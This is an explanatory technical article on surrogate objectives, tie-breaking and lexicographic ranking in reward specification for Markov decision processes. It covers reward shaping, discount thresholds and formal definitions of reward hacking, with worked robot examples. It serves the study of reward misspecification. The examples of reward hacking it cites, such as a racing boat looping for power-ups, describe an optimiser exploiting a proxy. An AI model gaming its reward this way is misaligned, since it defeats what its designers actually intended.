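# Lexicographic and tie-breaking rules in reward specification

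## What are surrogate objectives, ties and lexicographic orders?

In optimisation and machine learning, a surrogate objective is a simpler objective that a designer gives an optimiser in place of the intended objective, which is what the designer actually wants maximised. Designers use surrogates because intended objectives are hard to write down or measure. The optimiser may be a solver that computes a plan from a complete description of the problem, or a training method that improves a system by trial and error, but either way it uses only the surrogate. Solutions tie when they all reach the surrogate's best value, and something other than the surrogate then determines which one the designer gets. A designer can control this choice with a lexicographic order, which ranks several objectives and uses each one only to choose among solutions that tie on every objective ranked above it.

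Surrogates attract most attention when they fail badly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls the surrogate a "proxy" and the intended objective the "true reward". Its examples include a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track, and universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings. In cases like these, a high score on the surrogate goes with a poor result. Ties are less dramatic. The solution the designer wants may well get the best possible surrogate score, but other solutions get the same score, and some of those can be bad.

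### Policies, rewards and returns

Most of the theory uses one model of decision-making, the Markov decision process (MDP). *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes it as a loop between an agent and its environment. At each time step, the agent observes a state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The probabilities of both depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters for the future. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot collects empty cans, and its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go back to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs out and somebody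 has to rescue it.

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of the rewards it earns:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E is the average over the randomness in both the environment and the policy's choices. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Usage varies a little. Skalse and Howe's group use "return" only for the sum earned on a single run and call its average the value of the policy.

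A solver that knows all the probabilities can compute a policy with the highest J. A reinforcement learner isn't given these probabilities, so it tries actions and observes what follows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the resulting policy is only approximately optimal. This matters for tie-breaking because a tie is an exact equality.

The optimal set of an objective contains every policy that reaches its maximum. If the set has more than one member, the members tie. In an exercise in Sutton and Barto's chapter, readers must explain why a maze-running robot never gets better at escaping. Its designer gives it a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The likely cause is a tie, because every policy that is certain to escape eventually has a return of exactly 1, however many steps it takes. The designer wanted a quick escape,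 but the return doesn't depend on speed. A reward of −1 for each step before the exit would remove the tie by making longer routes worse. Discounting would also remove it: with γ = 0.9, an escape on the tenth step is worth about 0.39 and an escape on the twentieth about 0.14.

Designers should not put everything they know into the reward. For a chess program, the same chapter recommends rewarding only winning, because a program that also earned reward for captured pieces might learn to take pieces even when that loses the game. Rewarding only winning leaves many policies tied for the highest reward, but all of them win the game.

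### A delivery robot with three routes

For example, a robot carrying parcels across a building can go through the hall, the garden or the cellar. Each route has a known chance that the parcel arrives and a known expected damage to things along the way.

| Route | Chance of delivery | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.95 | 3 |
| Garden | 0.95 | 1 |
| Cellar | 0.90 | 0 |

This example is an MDP with a single decision, in which the robot picks a route from the depot. It earns a reward of 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 otherwise, so a route's expected return is its chance of delivery. This reward is the surrogate objective, "deliver". The designer also cares about damage and would accept up to 50 units of it for one extra delivery. The intended objective is therefore 50 times the chance of delivery, minus damage. The hall scores 0.95 × 50 − 3 = 44.5, the garden 46.5 and the cellar 45,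 so the designer prefers the garden.

Under the surrogate, the hall and the garden tie for best at 0.95, and the cellar scores lower. The optimal set contains more than these two routes, because a policy may choose between them at random. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose also delivers 95% of its parcels, with expected damage of 2. Every other mixture of the two has the same delivery rate, so maximizing the surrogate fixes the delivery chance at 0.95 but allows any expected damage from 1 to 3.

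### Ranking the objectives

The designer can break the tie by adding damage as a second objective, consulted only when delivery ties. It is convenient to write each route as a list of two returns and to put a minus sign before damage, so that more is better in both places: hall (0.95, −3), garden (0.95, −1), cellar (0.90, 0). Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give the standard rule for comparing two such lists, u and v:

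u >lex v if there is a position k with u₁ = v₁, …, uₖ₋₁ = vₖ₋₁ and uₖ > vₖ

A lexicographic order ranks two lists by the first entry where they differ. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words this way. "Cabin" comes before "cable" because the words first differ at the fourth letter, where "i" comes before "l", and later letters have no effect.

The garden and the hall tie on the first entry, and the garden wins on the second because −1 beats −3. The garden also beats the cellar, because 0.95 beats 0.90 on the first entry, so the damage figures don't matter. It would still win if its expected damage were a million. A designer who uses a lexicographic order accepts that, as Shakerinava and his co-authors put it, the tiniest gain in the first objective outranks a large gain in the second. The order of the objectives matters just as much, since the cellar would win if damage came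 first and delivery second.

Equivalently, a lexicographic order can be described as a process of elimination. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) start with all policies, keep those that maximise the first return, then keep those among them that maximise the second, and so on down the list. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) describes the same procedure. For the robot, the first pass keeps the hall route, the garden route and any mixture of the two. The second keeps only the garden route, since any share of trips through the hall adds damage. Planning algorithms can also eliminate actions in each state instead of whole policies. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) does this, on the grounds that several actions typically reach the first objective's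 best value or come very close to it.

Options can still be tied after every objective has been applied. If a fourth route had the same two numbers as the garden route, the ranking could not separate them. One of the algorithms in the paper by Skalse, Hammond and their co-authors then chooses at random from the remaining actions.

Ranked objectives are much older than reinforcement learning. In operations research they belong to goal programming, a method for getting as close as possible to several targets at once. *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations (Part I)* (Charnes and Cooper, 1975) dates the method to about 1952. The paper distinguishes relative weights, which let a gain on one goal offset a loss on another, from "preemptive weights", which are so far apart that no multiple of a lower weight can equal a higher one.

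### Ranking, weighting and constraining

A ranking of objectives is easy to confuse with a weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a number and adds the results, or with a constraint, which holds one objective to a fixed limit while another is optimised. All three can select the same policy, as they sometimes do on the robot's routes.

| Rule | Policy selected |
|---|---|
| Ranking: delivery first, damage second | Garden |
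| Weighted sum: one delivery worth 50 units of damage | Garden |
| Weighted sum: one delivery worth 10 units of damage | Cellar |
| Constraint: least damage with delivery at least 0.95 | Garden |
| Constraint: least damage with delivery at least 0.92 | Garden on 40% of trips, cellar on 60% |
| Constraint: least damage with delivery at least 0.90 | Cellar |
| Constraint: least damage with delivery at least 0.97 | None qualifies |

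A weighted sum sets a rate at which it trades one objective for another. If one delivery counts as much as 10 units of damage, the cellar scores 9, the garden 8.5 and the hall 6.5, so the garden's five extra deliveries in every hundred do not make up for its damage. The ranking has no such rate. It agrees with the weighted sum at 50 units per delivery, and whenever the rate is above 20, but only because of the numbers in the table. A weighted sum can also create ties. At a rate of exactly 20, the garden and the cellar both score 18.

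A designer who uses a constraint has to choose its limit in advance. If the limit is a delivery chance of at least 0.97, no policy satisfies it, because no route reaches that chance. A limit of 0.90 leads to the cellar, because a delivery chance above the limit earns no credit. With a limit of 0.92, the least damaging policy that satisfies it chooses the route at random, taking the garden with probability 0.4 and the cellar with probability 0.6, for a delivery chance of exactly 0.92 and expected damage of 0.4. Shakerinava and his co-authors point out more generally that the best policy under a constraint may have to randomise, whereas a ranked problem with finitely many states and actions, and ordinary discounting, always has a best policy that does not.

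To get the garden from this constraint, the designer has to set the limit at exactly 0.95, which requires knowing the best available delivery chance in advance. With a ranking, the designer doesn't need to know that level. Skalse, Hammond and their co-authors count this as an advantage for safety requirements, where the designer may not know how safe the system can be. Reversing the constraint doesn't make it a tie-breaker either, because "Deliver as often as possible with damage of at most 3" allows both the hall and the garden and leaves them tied.

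Shakerinava and colleagues compare the three rules on a path-planning problem in which a short cut runs through an unsafe region. Ranking risk first gives a path that avoids the region, while the weighted penalty gives a shorter path through it. The constraint can give either path, depending on the limit, and matches the ranking when the permitted risk is zero. The example is a drawing rather than an experiment, and it favors the ranking because a fully safe path exists and is only somewhat longer. They concede that ranked objectives suit only cases where the objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. The robot's designer does not face such a case, since someone who would accept 50 units of damage for a delivery would not accept a million. The ranking works for this designer only because the three routes include no choice on which the ranking and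 the designer would disagree.

### Three questions to keep apart

A robot with the surrogate "deliver" could end up in the hall for several reasons that call for different repairs, so it isn't enough to say that the objective was wrong.

One question is whether the surrogate's optimal set contains the intended solution. This depends on the two objectives and the available routes, not on the optimiser. For the designer who values a delivery at 50 units of damage, the intended solution is the garden, which is in the set. For a designer who values it at 10, the intended solution is the cellar, which the surrogate rules out, so no tie-breaking rule can select it.

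When several routes tie for best, some tie-breaking rule always determines which one is chosen, even if nobody wrote one down. A program that goes through the routes in alphabetical order, and replaces its current choice only when it finds a strictly better one, returns the garden. If it instead replaces its choice whenever the next route is at least as good, it returns the hall, which has three times the damage. A programmer could write either version without thinking about damage. A training method has no list to go through, but it also ends at one policy rather than another, perhaps because of its starting point or how it takes its steps.

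If the designer does state a ranking, a planner that has the table of routes can follow it by simple comparison. A learning system has only estimates, and a run of lucky trips might put the hall at 0.951 and the garden at 0.949, so that they no longer tie. Unless the designer allows a tolerance, a margin within which values count as equal, the system then picks the hall without considering the damage.

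## When does a simpler objective have the same best solution as the intended one?

A surrogate can safely replace the intended objective when every policy that is optimal under the surrogate is also optimal under the intended objective. The surrogate may exclude some of the intended objective's optimal policies, but the designer can accept any optimal policy the optimiser returns. If only some of the surrogate's optimal policies are also optimal under the intended objective, the tie-breaking rule determines whether the optimiser returns one of them.

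For the delivery robot, the two sets merely overlap. The intended set contains only the garden route, but the surrogate's set also contains the hall, so optimizing the surrogate may not give the intended route. The surrogate is sufficient when its set lies inside the intended one. Suppose the designer of the maze robot only needs it to get out and doesn't mind how long it takes. A reward of −1 per step is then stricter than necessary, but this does no harm because the quickest escapes are all escapes. The two sets can also have no policy in common, as for the designer who wanted the cellar.

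A constant reward, which gives the same number for every action in every state, is the extreme case of overlap. All policies have the same return under it, so every policy is optimal, including the intended one and the worst one. Skalse and colleagues note in their work on reward hacking that a constant reward never ranks two policies in the opposite order to any other reward. A surrogate can therefore never conflict with the intended objective and still be useless. The same problem affects inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour by assuming they are maximising it. A constant reward fits any behaviour, so an inferred reward can't be judged by fit alone.

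### Bonuses that leave the optimum alone

Designers often add bonus rewards to help a learner through a task whose real reward comes late. This is called reward shaping, and it turns the original reward into a surrogate. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell identified a form of bonus that keeps the optimal set exactly as it was. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

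F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that the second bracket contributes, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. With γ below 1 and finitely many states, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as the run continues, so the bonuses of an endless run total −Φ(s₀). Averaging over runs gives

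J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

where J′ is the return with the bonuses included. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. The best policies stay best and ties stay ties. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, the order of all the other policies is unchanged too.

A bonus of another form can let an agent gain reward by repeating a loop. Suppose a corridor has two cells, A and B, and an exit beyond B. A robot starts in A and earns 1 for leaving, with γ = 0.9. To encourage the robot, the designer adds 0.5 for each step from A to B, but no penalty for stepping back.

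| Bonus | Return for leaving at once | Return for pacing between A and B forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 for each step from A to B | 1.4 | 2.63 |
| Potential of 0.5 in B, 0 in A and at the exit | 0.9 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, the robot never leaves and collects 0.5 on every second step, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.63. With the potential, the step from A to B gives 0.45 and the step back gives −0.5 one step later, which is −0.45 after discounting, so the two cancel.

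Every step of a loop can earn a positive potential-based bonus, so *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common claim that these bonuses always cancel around a loop. If both cells have a potential of −2 and the exit has 0, each step between the cells earns 0.2, and a robot that paces forever collects a discounted total of 2. A robot that leaves earns a bonus of 2 on the last step, which brings its total to 2.9. Leaving still beats pacing by 0.9, exactly as it did without any bonus.

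That example depends on the exit having zero potential. If the exit's potential were also −2, the final bonus would be 0.2 instead of 2, leaving would be worth 1.28, and pacing would win. When a run can end, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't shrink to zero, and it may differ between policies. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) therefore follows a 2017 result by Grześ and requires every terminal state to have zero potential. Under that condition, the potential can be a bad guess, though that can slow learning, and it can even change during training. The paper's method relies on this because it keeps revising its potential with guidance from a model that takes both images and text.

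The terminal condition is easy to overlook. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) divides one reward for a whole sequence among the sequence's parts. Its proof that the optimal policy is unchanged sets γ = 1 and uses a running total of the shares as the potential, which is generally not zero at the end. The conclusion holds only to the extent that the shares add up to the original reward, because the bonuses then just scale that reward up. Extensions of the theorem need similar care. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that one published method for converting other bonuses into potential form changes the optimal policy in some cases.

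Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a designer knows nothing about the environment's transition probabilities or original reward, potential-based bonuses are the only transition bonuses guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it. A designer who knows the environment can also use some other bonuses. In the corridor, the plain bonus for stepping from A to B is harmless as long as it stays below about 0.21, because pacing then earns less than leaving. The limit depends on the corridor and the discount factor, and with γ = 0.99 it falls to about 0.02.

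### Choosing the optimal set first

A designer could also start from the policy and look for a reward that makes it optimal. This is always possible for a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a simple construction. The reward is 0 for the action the policy takes in each state and −1 for any other action, so any departure from the policy earns less than following it. But the designer must already know the right action in every state, which leaves little to optimise.

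Skalse and Abate show that a reward function can make every policy in a set optimal, and no others, only if each state has a list of permitted actions and the set consists of all policies that use only those actions. For such a set, their construction assigns a reward of 0 to permitted actions and −1 to all others. The condition is necessary because whether an action is optimal in a state depends only on the best return available after it. So if two actions are optimal in one state and two are optimal in another, all four combinations are optimal.

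This rules out some ordinary instructions. "Always go in the same direction" lets a robot go in any direction from any cell of a grid, as long as it never changes direction. But any reward that makes going north everywhere and going east everywhere both optimal also makes zigzagging optimal. A reward also can't make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if the even mixture is optimal, always playing rock is too.

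*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies these sets of acceptable policies in more detail. It requires all the acceptable policies to tie for the highest return from the starting state, and all other deterministic policies to score lower. One of its examples has two states with two actions each, and the acceptable policies use each action in exactly one state. No reward meets the requirement for this set, for the reason just given. In another example, the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one solely in a state that the agent never reaches, so the two have the same return from the start under any reward. Skalse and Abate's condition would allow this set, so it applies only if policies must be optimal in every state, including unreachable ones. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses the same example and treats the two policies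 as interchangeable because they lead to the same outcomes, which is reasonable if the designer cares only about outcomes.

Abel and colleagues also give a method that finds a suitable reward when one exists and reports failure when none does. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for the policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these visit frequencies, so the requirements become linear equations and inequalities in the unknown rewards. A linear program can solve them in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. If the designer restricts rewards to a fixed list of values instead of letting them take any value, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

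To measure how common these failures are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all the environments, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures were more common when the policies in a set differed more. A suitable reward existed more often under a weaker requirement, which let acceptable policies have different returns as long as each had a higher return than every unacceptable one. The surrogate's optimal policies then only have to be among the acceptable ones.

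Containment is enough for safety. A designer who would accept either of the two policies in the four-policy example can pick one and reward only that, which Skalse and Abate's construction always allows. The reward then no longer treats the two as equally good, which matters if something else, such as a secondary objective, was going to choose among the acceptable policies later.

Abel and colleagues also compared a designed reward with the usual one in a small grid world from a standard textbook, where 35% of a robot's moves slip sideways. The usual reward is 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a fire. The acceptable set held two very cautious policies, which never step towards the fire and rely on slips to get past it. Across 50 runs, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of them under the designed reward. Under the usual reward, it settled close to the acceptable policies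 but did not quite match them, because that reward doesn't encode the same degree of caution and makes slightly different policies optimal.

Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. The designer therefore needs to know where the system will run, even if the task never changes.

### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

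Discounted reward is often a surrogate objective. Many designers care about long-run performance and discount only because algorithms for discounted problems are simpler and more reliable. Long-run performance can be defined as the average reward per step over an endless run. A policy that is optimal under a discount factor close enough to 1 also maximises this average, but how close the factor must be depends on the environment.

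Suppose a robot can idle for a reward of 0 or take a penalty of 1 to attempt a three-stage task. Each stage succeeds with probability 1/10, and any failure sends the robot back to the start, where it must take the penalty again to retry. Once it completes all three stages, it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. Attempting the task has a long-run average reward of 1 and idling has an average of 0, so attempting is better by that measure. But the robot takes the penalty 1,000 times on average before it succeeds. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth only 100, so idling is optimal.

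This is a small instance of a chain that Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, use to show how demanding the discount factor can be. They write ρ for (1 − γ)/γ, which behaves like an interest rate and approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. In this instance the robot is indifferent when

1000 ρ(1 + ρ)² = 1

which gives a γ of about 0.999. Above that value the discounted optimum is to attempt the task. A fourth stage with the same odds would raise the threshold to about 0.9999.

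A policy that stays optimal for all discount factors γ sufficiently close to 1 is called Blackwell optimal, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has one. For a fixed policy, the return solves a system of linear equations whose coefficients involve γ, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' returns is also such a ratio, so unless it is zero for every γ, it is zero at only finitely many values. Above the largest of these values across all pairs of policies and all starting states, the ranking of the policies from each starting state stays the same.

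Before that point the optimum can switch back and forth. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, give an example with one decision and three actions, X, Y and Z. X gives a reward of 1 immediately. Y gives 0, then 6, then −8. Z gives 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. Their discounted returns are 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². Without discounting, the totals are 1, −2 and 8/9, so X is the intended choice for a designer who wants the highest total.

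| Discount factor | Optimal actions | Relation to the intended set, {X} |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | X | Equal |
| 1/4 | X and Y | Overlap |
| Between 1/4 and 1/2 | Y | Nothing in common |
| 1/2 | X and Y | Overlap |
| Between 1/2 and 3/4 | X | Equal |
| 3/4 | X and Z | Overlap |
| Above 3/4 | X | Equal |

X is optimal at every discount factor from 1/2 upwards, but a solver run at exactly 3/4 may return Z, which is also optimal there. Grand-Clément and Petrik say that earlier work often overlooked this difference. They define the Blackwell discount factor as the value above which every discounted optimum is Blackwell optimal, which is 3/4 in this example. They also prove that two policies can alternate as the sole optimum over any odd number of intervals, with any choice of boundaries. A designer who raises γ a few times and sees the same policy each time therefore cannot be sure that it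 won't change at a higher γ.

The average reward can't separate X, Y and Z. It ignores anything earned in a finite time, so it is 0 for all three. Blackwell optimality breaks this tie, and it does so lexicographically. When γ is close to 1, a policy's return has the form

g/ρ + h + c₁ρ + c₂ρ² + …

where g is the average reward and h measures what the policy gains or loses before it settles into its long-run behaviour. As ρ shrinks, each term outweighs all the later ones, so the ranked objectives are g, h, c₁ and so on. In the example, h is 1 for X, −2 for Y and 8/9 for Z. Allamigeon and colleagues restate a 1969 result by Veinott that a Blackwell-optimal policy is best in this lexicographic order. They add that the number of terms one has to compare grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of states, for rewards of a fixed size. Every Blackwell-optimal policy is therefore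 also optimal for the average reward, so with γ above the threshold, the discounted optimal set lies inside the average-reward one.

To use this result, a designer needs a value of γ that is known to be high enough. Grand-Clément and Petrik gave the first general formula for such a value, which assumes only that the MDP's rewards and probabilities are fractions. The formula is very conservative. For the three-stage task, it requires γ to be within about 10⁻⁹¹ of 1, although the true threshold is about 0.999. Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers can't represent such a value, because the closest one below 1 is about 10⁻¹⁶ away.

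The newer bound of Allamigeon and colleagues is far closer. Let n be the number of states, W the largest reward in absolute value, with all rewards whole numbers, and M a common denominator of the transition probabilities. Any discount factor with

ρ < 1 / (4 W Mⁿ⁻¹ B)

is high enough, where B is the largest binomial coefficient for n + 1 items. The three-stage task has n = 4, W = 1, M = 10 and B = 10, so a γ above 0.999975 is enough. Their chain shows that the factor Mⁿ⁻¹ is unavoidable in general, although nobody knows whether B is. Removing chance from the environment doesn't remove the difficulty either. They construct deterministic problems in which the gap between the threshold and 1 shrinks faster than any fixed power of the number of states, but the best guarantee for such problems is still well short of matching these examples.

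Setting γ as close to 1 as possible is a poor fallback, partly because many algorithms then need time that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) or faster. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a second problem, caused by limited numerical precision. If γ is too near 1, the computation effectively compares only the first term or two of the series, so policies that differ only in later terms look tied and the solver may return one that isn't Blackwell optimal. The paper recommends a discount factor above the threshold but not too close to 1. A designer with a full description of the environment can compute a bound on the threshold, but a reinforcement learner has no such description. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) calls choosing the discount factor the main difficulty of this approach, because the threshold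 is generally unknown.

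## Is it enough that the two objectives agree on the best solution?

Agreement on the best solution is enough if the optimiser is certain to reach it and the available policies never change. Otherwise the ranking of the worse policies matters too. Training often stops short of the optimum, so the designer may get a policy that only scores better than the ones before it. The options can also change after the designer has checked the objectives. If the garden closes for the winter, the delivery robot's surrogate selects the hall, because the hall has a higher chance of delivery than the cellar. But the designer who values a delivery at 50 units of damage prefers the cellar, which scores 45 to the hall's 44.5.

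In their paper on reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues therefore ask whether a policy change that raises the surrogate return could ever lower the intended return. They make no assumption about the path training takes or where it stops.

### Hackable pairs and simplifications

Two reward functions form a hackable pair if there are two available policies, π and π′, with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

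where J₁ and J₂ are the returns under the two rewards. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. The delivery robot's two objectives are hackable because they rank the hall and the cellar in opposite ways. Both inequalities are strict, so a tie under one reward never makes a pair hackable. Constant rewards, which the paper calls trivial, are therefore always unhackable. Two rewards that rank all the policies identically, such as a reward with and without potential-based bonuses, are equivalent and also unhackable. The paper looks for unhackable pairs of any other kind.

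A surrogate is a simplification of the intended objective if it turns at least one strict preference into a tie, reverses none, and keeps every existing tie. Any simplification is unhackable with respect to the intended objective. The converse is false, because an unhackable surrogate may also turn ties in the intended objective into strict preferences.

### The cleaning robot

The paper's main example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a value, and the return is the sum of the values of the rooms the robot cleans. In all four cases below, cleaning all three rooms maximizes the intended objective.

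| Intended values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Surrogate values | Surrogate's best policies | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | All three rooms | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | All three rooms | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Attic and bedroom, with or without the kitchen | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Any combination that includes the attic | Yes |

In the second case, both objectives have the same single best policy, which is to clean the whole house. The designer values cleaning only the kitchen at 3 and cleaning only the attic and bedroom at 2.5. The surrogate assigns them 1 and 2. A robot that follows the surrogate does no harm if it can always finish the house. If its battery lasts only long enough for the kitchen or the other two rooms, it cleans the other two, although the designer would prefer a clean kitchen.

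The third case is the reverse, an unhackable pair whose surrogate leaves a bad policy tied for best. To raise its surrogate return, the robot must clean at least one more room, the attic or the bedroom, which adds at least 1 to the intended return. Neglecting the kitchen can lower the intended return by at most 1, so it never falls overall. But a robot that reaches the surrogate's optimum may never clean the kitchen. Sharing a best policy therefore doesn't guarantee that a pair is unhackable, nor does unhackability guarantee that every policy tied for best is good.

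The definition is also symmetric, so we can't use it to tell which of two rewards would make the better surrogate. If the designer cares only about the attic and bedroom, and the surrogate rewards all three rooms equally, the pair is the same as in the third case, so it is still unhackable. But the surrogate's only optimal policy is now to clean all three rooms, which is also one of the designer's best policies.

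Skalse and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that a designer can omit details if, taken together, they matter less than any single detail that remains. The rule fails if "details" means rooms. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 0.7, and the surrogate leaves out the kitchen. The surrogate then ranks the bedroom alone above the attic and kitchen together, by 1.5 to 1, although the designer prefers the attic and kitchen, by 1.7 to 1.5. For the rule to work, the difference between the attic and the bedroom must count as a detail too, and at 0.5 it is smaller than the kitchen's 0.7. The paper offers no general test for this robot beyond checking that no two sets of rooms come out in opposite orders.

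A designer also can't choose ties one at a time. To ignore the attic when the other two rooms are clean, the designer has to set its value to 0 in the surrogate, and cleaning it then adds nothing in any other case either.

### When the robot can choose at random

Even the first case in the table becomes hackable if the robot can choose rooms at random. Suppose it cleans each room some of the time, then starts cleaning the attic 3 percentage points more often and the kitchen 2 points less often. The surrogate return rises by 0.01, but the intended return changes by 0.03 × 1 − 0.02 × 2 = −0.01.

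The same thing happens in any MDP because a policy's return is linear in its visit counts, which are the expected discounted numbers of times it takes each action in each state. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, the points with equal return under a reward form a flat surface. With two rewards, each point lies on two such surfaces, one for each reward. If the surfaces cross, some small step between them raises one return and lowers the other. If they coincide, the two returns increase either in opposite directions, which makes the rewards hackable, or in the same direction, which makes them equivalent.

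This argument works only if the policy can be changed slightly in any direction. Skalse and colleagues' first theorem therefore requires the policy set to contain an open set, meaning some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to it. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set and neither is trivial there, they are equivalent. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, all states reachable and a discount factor below 1, but nothing else about how the environment works.

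The set of all stochastic policies meets the condition, as does the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in each state. So does the set of policies whose surrogate return is within some margin of the best, however small the margin. Training to near-optimality is therefore not enough to rule out a reversal, although a smaller margin may leave only small ones. On any of these sets, a surrogate that drops some distinctions between policies must also reverse a preference somewhere, unless it is constant.

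*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem without using linearity. It compares the gradients of the two returns, the directions in which small policy changes raise each return fastest. If the gradients point in different directions at some policy, a small change raises one return and lowers the other. If they point the same way wherever neither is zero, the two returns rank all policies identically. The proof also applies when the designer has the right reward but a wrong model of how the environment responds to actions.

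### Finite sets of policies

With a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite MDP, there may be no small step that reverses a preference. Skalse and colleagues prove in their second theorem that, for such a set, every reward has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. They gradually turn the reward into its negative, which eventually reverses every strict preference. Each one must pass through a tie before it reverses. At the first new tie, no preference has reversed yet, so the reward at that point is the partner.

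For the cleaning robot with values 1, 1.5 and 3, lowering the kitchen's value from 3 to 2.5 makes the kitchen tie with the attic and bedroom together. All other preferences stay strict and in the same direction, so the result is a simplification. It is hardly simpler in practice, since the designer still needs a value for every room.

The theorem as first published required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this is not enough, because if there are only two policies, a new tie between them makes the reward trivial. The same problem arises whenever all the visit counts lie on one line, so the corrected theorem excludes that case.

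Simplifications need a stronger condition because they must keep every tie in the intended objective. Each tie gives a difference in visit counts that the surrogate has to ignore. Let k be the number of independent differences between tied policies, and d the number of independent differences among all the policies. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when

k ≤ d − 2

The published theorem is too loose by one because it uses the number of independent visit-count vectors, d + 1, instead of the number of independent differences between them, d. It would imply that any two policies with different returns have a non-trivial simplification, which is impossible.

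If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1 and rewards must add up over rooms, then d = 3. The three rooms tie, so k = 2 and the condition fails. Any surrogate that keeps these ties gives every room the same value, so it is equivalent to the original, the reverse of it, or trivial. The surrogate with values 1, 1 and 0 is unhackable only because it splits a tie.

Skalse and colleagues also tested a small environment with two states and two actions. Its four deterministic policies can be strictly ranked in 24 ways, but reward functions can produce only 12 of these rankings. Whenever three of the policies had equal returns, the fourth did too.

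Some infinite sets contain no open set, and for these the answer varies. Suppose three policies A, B and C have intended returns of 2, 1 and 0 and surrogate returns of 2, 1 and 1. If the robot can use A or any random mixture of B and C, the surrogate is a simplification. If it can mix A with either of the others, the pair is hackable. Switching from a mixture of 20% A and 80% B to one of 40% A and 60% C raises the surrogate return from 1.2 to 1.4 but lowers the intended return from 1.2 to 0.8.

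### Weaker definitions

Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will be hackable with respect to a reward that captures everything people value. They also call their definition "arguably too strict", because a single reversal makes a pair of rewards hackable, even if the reversal is tiny or involves policies that training would never find. A dishwashing robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning its job, so its reward's low ranking of that outcome hardly matters. A hackable pair need not lead to bad behaviour, and Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring small reversals or weighting them by how likely training is to encounter them.

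If the two rewards never differ by more than c on any step, each policy's two returns differ by at most c/(1 − γ). A change that raises the surrogate return can therefore lower the intended return by at most 2c/(1 − γ), which is 20 when c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that many realistic surrogates are wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, so no useful c exists.

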